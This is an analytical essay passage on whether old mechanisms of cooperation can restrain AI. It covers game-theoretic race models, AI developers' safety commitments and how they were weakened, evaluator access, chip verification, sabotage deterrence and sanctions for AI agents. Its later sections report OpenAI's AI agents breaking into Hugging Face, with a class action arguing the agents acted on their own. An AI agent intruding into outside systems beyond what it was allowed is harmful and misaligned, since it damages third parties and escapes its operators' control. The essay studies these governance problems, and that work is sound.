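INPO's warnings about Peach Bottom had little effect for more than two years, while operators slept in the control room. The reactors did not fail, so the industry could still remove the managers and keep operating. Most older methods also rely on the community being able to survive a first offence. A farmer in Castellón paid his fine after taking the water, and the canal kept running. If a technology can cause global harm, the first offence may do all the damage.

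The argument that the old methods can restrain such a technology has four premises:

1. Others can see a violation soon enough to respond.
2. The parties will meet again, so they care how others will treat them later.
3. The others can still punish the violator afterwards.
4. The group survives the first offences and can learn from them.

If all four hold, an agreement on AI or engineered viruses works like a village commons on a larger scale, but the record of the commons is a much weaker guide if any fails.

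### Being seen and meeting again

Detection doesn't have to be certain. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, extends the repeated-game condition to cheating that others notice only with probability ψ. Cooperation holds when

(1 − δ)(T − R) ≤ δψ(R − P)

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation can last if the others notice at least one breach in nine. If a successful breach is worth 21 instead of 5, they have to notice every one. The formula also assumes no false alarms. Real inspectors can raise them, and if one alarm triggers permanent retaliation, a single mistake could end cooperation.

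The assumption that the parties will meet again is fairly safe for large states and companies, which deal with one another constantly. It fails for someone who acts once and disappears, and for a government that expects the next round to decide the outcome of all later ones.

### A lead that ends retaliation

In the same game, steady cooperation is worth 30 points and cheating is worth 14. Now suppose that defecting also has a chance *e* of giving the defector a decisive lead, after which it collects 5 points every round and nobody can retaliate. If the attempt fails, the other player retaliates for ever as before. Defecting is then worth

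5 + 0.9 × [50*e* + 10(1 − *e*)] = 14 + 36*e*

Cooperation scores at least as well only while *e* is at most 16/36, or about 0.44. More patience raises this limit only slightly, to 0.5 as the discount factor approaches 1, because a patient player also values a permanent lead more. If the lead brings 20 points a round instead of 5, the limit falls to about 0.09. A player who thinks its rival's chance is above the limit has a reason to move first, even if it would have preferred to be left alone.

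Decisive leads may be rare. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for just four years. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI are even shorter, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Dasdan adds that AI capabilities, unlike conquered territory, can be copied, stolen or rediscovered by rivals.

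This is a good reason to doubt that a lead would be permanent, but the figures are from 2025 and measure a gap in performance, not what a lead would let its owner do. A company may also have stronger systems than it has released. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that a longer delay between building a system and deploying it makes cheating more attractive, because the cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

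### When the cheat is also in danger

The calculation so far leaves out any danger to the defector. Suppose there is a chance *d* that the attempt causes a disaster that leaves both players with nothing in later rounds. Defecting is then worth 5 + (1 − *d*)(9 + 36*e*). A player with a 60% chance of a decisive lead does better to cooperate if *d* is above about 18%. For a player certain to get the lead unless disaster strikes, the threshold is about 44%. Fear of an accident can therefore restrain a player whom nobody else could punish.

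Several recent papers use this point to dispute the claim that rivals are bound to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The model assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys of AI researchers.

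A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the choice. Two equal states value winning at 1 and losing at 0, and a catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later. If one races alone, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 15% chance. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, and each is equally likely to win if there is none. When the rival pauses, pausing is better if 0.5 is more than 0.85 − 0.15C, so C must be above about 2.3. When the rival races, pausing is better only if −0.15C is more than 0.375 − 0.25C, so C must be above 3.75.

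| Stable outcome | Losing is worth 0 | Losing is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 2.3 | C below 1.3 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | C from 2.3 to 3.75 | C from 1.3 to 2.3 |
| Both pause | C above 3.75 | C above 2.3 |

As in the full model, a pause becomes easier to sustain when the loser has less to fear. Roussel and colleagues also find cases where the leading state pauses while the trailing state races because it sees a small chance to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency among players in a game whose payoffs make the temptation strong.

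Two players who always develop unsafely average 68 points if they escape disaster, while two who always develop safely average 59, so both do better by developing unsafely unless the risk of disaster is above about 13%.

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that care only about profit. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and if either firm's technology gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and by 6% when both keep pace with safety research. Both firms then prefer the slower pace if racing carries more than about a 4% risk of disaster a year, but they may still not keep to it. In the full model, firms race when the risk is low and may either race or hold back when it is intermediate. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high.

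These models show that a race is not inevitable, but not that governments and companies believe the danger is great enough to stop racing. Restraint that depends on fear will not hold back an actor who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

### The least careful actor

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) used the term weakest-link goods for those where the amount everyone enjoys is the smallest amount that anyone provides. For example, if neighbours each maintain one stretch of a sea wall, the lowest stretch lets in the water. Hirshleifer showed that people neglect such goods less than ordinary public goods. A neighbour who lets his stretch crumble floods his own land too. But nobody gains by building higher than the lowest stretch, so one careless neighbour can also discourage the rest from maintaining theirs.

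Disease eradication is a real example, because a disease disappears from the world only if every country vaccinates enough people. To eliminate the disease, a country must vaccinate a share of 1 − 1/R₀ of its population, where R₀ is the number of people each infected person would infect if no one were immune. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the share is about 83%. After Botswana had eliminated smallpox, the disease came back from South Africa.

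Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* shows that self-interest may not be enough even in disease eradication. As other countries eliminate a disease, the last one faces less risk of importing it and so has less reason to eliminate it at home, although doing so would rid the whole world of it. Eradicating smallpox brought benefits about 90 times its cost, yet during the programme's first seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. The campaign succeeded anyway, partly because a country that failed one year could try again the next.

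A dangerous technology may not allow a second attempt. Suppose ten actors each have a 1% chance a year of a disastrous breach. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, in one year and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, in ten. If nine of them cut their risk to 0.1% and the tenth stays at 1%, the yearly total falls to about 2%. If the tenth becomes careless and its risk rises to 10%, the total is about 11%, slightly worse than before the other nine improved. (This assumes that the breaches are independent and that nobody learns from near misses, which could lower the risk over time.)

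### The most optimistic of several

None of the ten has to be selfish or malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which every member wants what is best for everyone and any one of them can act alone. Each estimates the value of some project, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If a single member has a chance *p* of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one of N members goes ahead is

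1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose a project's true value is −1, and each member of a group estimates that value with an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If members go ahead whenever their estimate is positive, one member alone will do so 16% of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four members and about 97% with twenty. The most optimistic member determines the outcome, even if the group's average estimate is accurate.

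In 1859 many people in Australia could have released wild rabbits. One landowner, Thomas Austin, did, expecting "a touch of home" and some hunting, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. The threat of punishment does little to deter someone like Austin, who expects his neighbours to thank him. He Jiankui partly fits this description, since he expected admiration but also wanted fame.

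Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can discuss the project, defer to the group, or raise their own standard of proof. In one version of the model, each member of a group of two should go ahead only if they estimate the project's value to be above 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold is 1. Members don't have to talk to one another, but they need a rough idea of how many others could act. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw in collective action regardless of what the agents are like.

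Conformity also has dangers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that people sometimes invoke the curse to stop others from acting. If a project needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic member can block it, which Bostrom and colleagues count as the same problem in reverse. Exposing a dangerous experiment is also a unilateral act, and conformity can discourage it. If any of He Jiankui's sixty confidants had looked to the others for guidance, they would have seen them keeping quiet.

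### Watching everyone

A few people may want destruction for its own sake. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines physicists discovering how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning those materials would be almost impossible, and the secret would get out sooner or later. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

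The argument for surveillance starts from the claim that some people would destroy a city whatever happened to them afterwards. The threat of punishment would not deter them, even if the police caught every one. Bostrom thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them could easily destroy a city, the authorities would have to stop them beforehand, which would require watching everyone closely enough to notice the preparations. Every state would have to take part, because a plotter could work in any country that refused.

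Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom also warns that a despotic government could use the system to prevent rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views, and people who knew they were being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. If a world government fell into the wrong hands, political progress might end for good. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. The last danger has the same structure as the problem surveillance is meant to solve, because one seizure of power could do permanent harm and leave nobody able to punish it.

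Even a system run honestly would make many mistakes. Suppose it caught 99% of 8,000 plotters and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly a thousand for every plotter caught, and still miss 80 plotters.

Critics also question whether the danger is so great. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe, and doubts that we must assume technology will keep advancing. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The number of people who want to cause a catastrophe matters, since ordinary detectives could deal with ten but not 10,000. Bostrom himself suggests narrower measures for some threats, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to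 order so that laboratories would not need their own machines.

### Slow harms and scarce inputs

The fourth premise, that the group survives the first offences, is most likely to hold where harm builds up slowly. Bostrom's example is global warming. Emissions take years to accumulate to dangerous levels, so governments can hold polluters responsible afterwards and can tolerate a few who escape. Some harms from AI, such as the gradual loss of jobs or privacy, may be like this.

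In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) adds that new rules and institutions eventually made earlier upheavals governable, from the printing press to nuclear weapons. He expects the same of most uses of AI but makes an exception for rare, extreme risks. History is a poor guide to those, because a civilization that had destroyed itself would have left nobody to record the failure.

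The number of actors may also stay small. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. If each actor had a 1% yearly risk of a disastrous breach, the chance of at least one breach within ten years would be 26% with three actors and 63% with ten. Training the most advanced AI also takes scarce inputs, including specialised chips and large data centres that outsiders can partly observe.

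Dasdan nevertheless judges AI harder to coordinate than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on most of eight dimensions. Those weapons have mainly military uses, while AI systems bring profit as well as military power. Leading in AI also brings prestige rather than the stigma attached to chemical weapons. Inspectors can look for nuclear material, but developers can copy a trained model instantly and may be able to conceal its training.

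These ratings are one person's judgments, not measurements. Dasdan also combines ratings of five conditions into a "Tragedy Index", on which advanced AI scores 3,981 and climate change and nuclear rivalry each score 1,000. The fourfold gap comes largely from the scoring, which makes each step on the rating scale worth ten times the one before. If each step were worth twice the one before, AI would score only about 1.5 times as high as the other two. Dasdan also accepts that the problem may be one of trust, as in the middle row of the table above, where each side would hold back if it expected the other to.

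The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is most persuasive about what happens after the first success. When one country builds a bomb, it does not become easier for the next to enrich uranium. But once somebody releases a trained AI model, others can run it without paying to train it, and more efficient methods steadily reduce the computing power needed to match it. Controls on chips may therefore limit who builds the first dangerous system without stopping others from using copies of it.

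## Promises, breaches and penalties among AI developers

So few companies train the most advanced AI systems that they fit around one table at the White House in September 2026. They have made public safety promises since 2023, and researchers have checked how well they kept some of them. Most of these promises included no means of verification, and until recently the main penalty for breaking one was bad publicity.

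### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to have testers attack their models to find dangerous flaws, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report their models' capabilities and limits. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

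Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that made them on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

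A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Companies have good reasons to hide how they guard against theft, and some of the eleven mostly don't develop models. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so a company could not easily tell whether its rivals were keeping them. The July text also left a gap, because it covered only models more powerful than any then available, and a company that stayed slightly behind the leader had no obligations. The September version closed the gap by comparing each new model with the company's own best one.

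At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below their own threshold. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories never published a framework, including all three Chinese companies. This is the clearest breach on record, because anyone can check whether a document exists.

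*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%. These grades measure how much the companies promised, not whether they kept their promises. Many would be hard to break because the companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development.

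Even a fairly specific accusation led only to a denial. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. In August, *Time* reported that 60 British politicians had signed a letter accusing the company of violating its Seoul commitments. Google said it had honoured them.

### Rewriting the promise

A company can also weaken a promise before the time comes to keep it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of company frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, the companies did not clearly identify 64% of the important changes, including 30% that they did not mention even vaguely. They left 70% of weakened commitments unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

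The exact figures are uncertain because an AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu, who designed the scheme, individually reviewed about a third of the results. Some weakening may also be sensible, as when a test turns out to be useless, but outsiders can't judge that if they don't know what changed. Disclosure varies widely among developers. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its revisions, while xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions.

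In October 2024 Anthropic also disclosed small lapses of its own, including a round of tests finished three days after its three-month deadline. It judged that the risk had been minimal, then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. A heavy penalty would have discouraged such candour. But Anthropic was responsible for both detecting and judging its own breach, and it relaxed the rule afterwards.

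### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to give the staff in charge enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, to bring in outside auditors, and to have an independent board committee review the results. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

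The administration announced no means of enforcement. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the agreement a positive step in many ways. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger.

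The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies agreed to form safety teams, hire auditors and announce a process for introducing internal controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold the board review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

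The deadlines are an improvement on the 2023 promises, because a company will either have hired an auditor by New Year's Day or not. But each company hires its own auditor, and the minimum standards are internal, so a company could meet every deadline and still have weak controls. Outside audits with a similar weakness had no detectable effect in the chemical industry.

The government may still have some leverage over the signers. In October its AI task force told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the accord gives nobody power over models comparable to the nuclear regulator's power to close a plant.

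### If a rival drops its safeguards

Some companies have made their promises depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which covers the most serious risks from its models. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

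Anthropic made a deeper change to its policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company replaced its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, justifies the change on the grounds that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its present protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, but it makes some promises that depend on what its competitors do.

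| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary |
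| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard that it could adopt as easily | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor with such a model has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

"Highly capable" roughly means able to replace the company's researchers or to double the pace of AI progress. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had reached that threshold, based on what it expected from future models, so it may soon face the choices in the table. Anthropic will struggle to show that no rival is near, because OpenAI and Google are competing closely with it, and the first promise may therefore never apply. The second promise fails if even one rival is careless.

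AI developers have good reason to make their promises of restraint conditional on what their rivals do. Most social norms are conditional in the same way. A company that promises restraint whatever happens gives its rivals no reason to restrain themselves. Some safeguards also lose their value when a rival abandons them. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, blocking the same answer in another model protects few people.

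One defector can lead every other developer to drop its safeguards. Suppose there are five developers, and the first has no safeguards. The second will drop its own if one rival lacks them, the third if two do, the fourth if three do and the fifth if four do. All five end up without safeguards, although four of them would have kept theirs if all their rivals had done the same. If the second developer had tolerated one defector, only the first would have gone without safeguards.

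Standards can also slip without open defection. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. If five companies in turn each raise the existing risk by 10%, these seemingly small increases raise the total by 61%.

These clauses are also poor punishments. A company that relaxes its safeguards to keep up may cancel the defector's head start, but the public bears much of the added danger. This is a little like contributors in the token game responding to a free rider by keeping their own tokens, except that here bystanders lose too.

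Whether a condition is reasonable therefore depends on the harm. It makes sense where a rival's release has made a safeguard pointless. It makes much less sense for the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, because each careless company adds to those risks. In both policies the company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, decides whether the condition has been met. An outside body could make that decision, and could restore the safeguard once the rival had adopted it.

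Anthropic's supporters point out that the company had warned, in earlier versions of its policy, that it might revise key commitments if others did not make similar ones. Critics reply that the old text clearly stated when the company would pause, and that readers believed it. Both descriptions can be true, and the next company to make an unconditional promise will probably find it harder to persuade anyone.

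### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" AI development that AI carries out. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Within days, the heads of several leading companies said that development needed to slow down.

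Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the most detailed plan. According to the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026), he wanted the leading companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments. He also ranked possible agreements with authoritarian states by difficulty. A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

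In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* added proposals for American law. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices, and the government would be able to block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

In 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind outlined an international research centre for AI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a monitor like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He has since proposed something smaller, a standards body for advanced AI. The experience of nuclear and financial self-regulators suggests that its success would depend heavily on whether a developer could refuse to join and still stay in business.

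David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry shapes to serve itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because mandatory assessments are easier for a company with thousands of staff than for a new competitor, and the craft guilds also defended their entry rules as protection for customers. But a rule can help both its author and the public, and some of these rules would hurt Anthropic. A waiting period for the strongest models, for example, burdens leading companies more than their rivals. The details will matter more than the motive, especially whether small developers are exempt and who controls the evaluators.

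Antitrust law is a more technical obstacle. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a worthy purpose may not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that cheap engineering would endanger the public. AI companies that agreed to release models more slowly might face a similar ruling. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of steps a company takes alone, but an agreement with competitors to slow down might need an exemption.

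The most serious objection is that Chinese developers could catch up. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead, and a waiting period delays each new generation of models by 90 days. If Chinese developers don't slow down, the lead is gone after three generations. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models. Amodei answers that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. This is persuasive for one or two generations, but a permanent speed limit would need China's agreement or some other way to hold back its developers.

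### Should careful people leave?

People outside these companies can stigmatize the work as a sanction, without waiting for a law. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued that people who feared advanced AI had given too little thought to slowing it. She listed many options, including encouraging stigma against risky work. On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, took a harder line in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had recently quit and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

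The usual reply is that shame drives out the most careful researchers first. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom worry a great deal about safety. If half of those 200 leave and only 5% of the others do, the company loses 140 people, or 14% of its researchers, but the share who worry a great deal about safety falls from 20% to about 12%. New recruits will tend to be people who don't mind the stigma.

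That loss matters only if careful employees can change what the company does. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If managers don't listen, a researcher who stays contributes labour without making the company much more cautious. But the July letter drew attention because its signers still worked in the industry.

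Past protests offer evidence both for and against relying on employees to restrain AI developers. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but Palantir took on the project. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. The board agreed to his return within days. Employees have power when nearly all of them act together, but at OpenAI they used it to overrule the board that was supposed to restrain the company.

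Employees who leave an AI developer may even start a competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety, and their company is now one of the leading AI developers. Employees will also have less leverage when they threaten to leave as AI does more of the research.

Employees who leave can warn others if they are free to talk. Until *Vox* exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. Anthropic now promises in its policy not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

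### Evaluators with office passes

Amodei's September plan called for outside evaluators to have badges, laptops and "ongoing, employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to this at once. The next month Anthropic gave such access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. This arrangement resembles the nuclear industry's peer inspections, except that the evaluators stay instead of visiting every two years.

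METR's first findings show how useful this can be. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

The same work also showed that a developer can limit what the public sees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative on the grounds that it might help other developers. That concern may well be valid, but without that evidence the public has to trust METR's judgment instead of checking it. OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed, and its evaluators work within an agreed scope.

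Evaluators also need specific commitments to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends turning a company's broad promises into specific controls, because reviewers may otherwise disagree about whether it has complied. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures made its models safe. No evaluator can order a company to stop, just as the nuclear inspectors could not make Peach Bottom's owner act.

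### Lawsuits and fines

Courts can do more. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable. Lawyers in a class action already under way over the same incident argue that OpenAI broke a state law against computer fraud and cannot defend itself by saying the agents acted on their own. If either case succeeds, other developers will have a financial reason to prevent such incidents, whether or not they have signed an accord.

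California requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would gain $50 million by releasing a model two weeks early, without the tests it had promised. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for this company. A fine of that size would deter the company if it thought the chance of paying was more than about 8%.

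A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. California requires a developer to justify any important change to its framework within 30 days, but Zhu notes that the state doesn't require a list of what changed. A company could therefore weaken several commitments and explain only the general purpose of the revision.

### Chips and inspectors

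National courts have little power over developers abroad, so governments have tried to control access to what those developers need. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. This form of exclusion works best when few suppliers can replace one that refuses to sell. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from one manufacturer in Taiwan.

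Smugglers have evaded the controls, bringing between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, according to a 2025 estimate by the think tank CNAS. In December 2025 Trump also said he would loosen the controls by letting Nvidia sell a powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. A government that shares in the sales has a reason to allow more of them, much like the rulers who took a share of the guilds' profits.

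Chips could also make a treaty easier to verify. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes one method. Each chip would occasionally store a record of the weights it was training, and the developer would keep a log of the whole training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that their records matched the declared training. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

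Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden project. If inspectors pick *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of the 5,000 is about

1 − 0.995ⁿ

With 600 chips, the figure is 95%. The calculation assumes that all chips are registered and keep accurate records. A country with 5,000 smuggled chips would pass every inspection. As training becomes more efficient, a forbidden project will also need fewer chips, so inspectors will have to examine more chips to find it.

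Some people want a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. They accept that this would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and might expose secrets to inspectors, but they think an unrestrained race would be worse. The treaty would also need a way to deal with states that refused to sign or were caught cheating, and the record of germ weapons and North Korea suggests that detection alone is not enough.

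### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it feared the rival was about to gain a decisive lead. It would start with covert means such as cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb data centres. Since each state knows this, none should try for such a lead. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike ordinary retaliation, the sabotage would happen before the rival succeeded, so the threat could work even if nobody would be able to punish the rival afterwards.

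To decide whether to sabotage a rival's AI project, a state needs a good estimate of the project's chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's decisive lead would do the state 100 units of harm, and that sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing the lead but a 5% chance of starting a war that does 500 units of harm. If *q* is the chance that the rival would gain the lead without sabotage, then sabotage prevents an average of 50*q* units of harm and risks an average of 25. It is worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.5. If the state's spies can only place *q* between 20% and 80%, the state doesn't know whether to attack, and its rival can't predict whether it will.

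The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made this uncertainty his main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres but may miss an advance in methods, and a false alarm could lead to an attack on a harmless project. By contrast, a state usually knows when nuclear missiles have hit it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfect knowledge, and that vague limits can still make a rival cautious. They are right that uncertainty can deter, but it can also tempt a state to hide its work or strike early.

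Sabotage may also only delay the danger. A developer can restore a damaged model from a copy or move its work to another data centre. If AI needs less computing power each year, saboteurs will find it harder to locate enough targets. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 likewise did not resolve the dispute over the country's nuclear programme.

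## Norms and sanctions for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself, such as buying goods, posting advertisements or writing software. Agents with different owners increasingly work in the same places, where one can gain by deceiving customers or overusing a shared resource. Authorities can take the company behind an agent to court, as California is doing with OpenAI, but only if they can identify it. Lawsuits are also slow, and an agent may act thousands of times before a judge hears the first case. Some researchers therefore want agents to face sanctions directly, from the platforms they use or from one another.

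### Why human sanctions lose their hold

An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses the term "normative competence" for the ability to notice a sanction, connect it with a particular act and behave differently afterwards. Johnson (2026) points out in *Deliberative Curation* that many agents can't do this because they keep no memory from one task to the next. Such an agent can lose its posting rights during one task and have no record of it in the next.

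Ridicule works in a small camp because people have to go on living with their critics. An AI agent has no such neighbours, and even if it could feel something like shame, it would need memory to carry the feeling into its next task. If an agent owns nothing, any fine falls on its owner, if it has one. The law doesn't treat the agent as an offender either. The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe compares telling an AI to obey the law at present to telling a cow to, because legal duties apply to persons.

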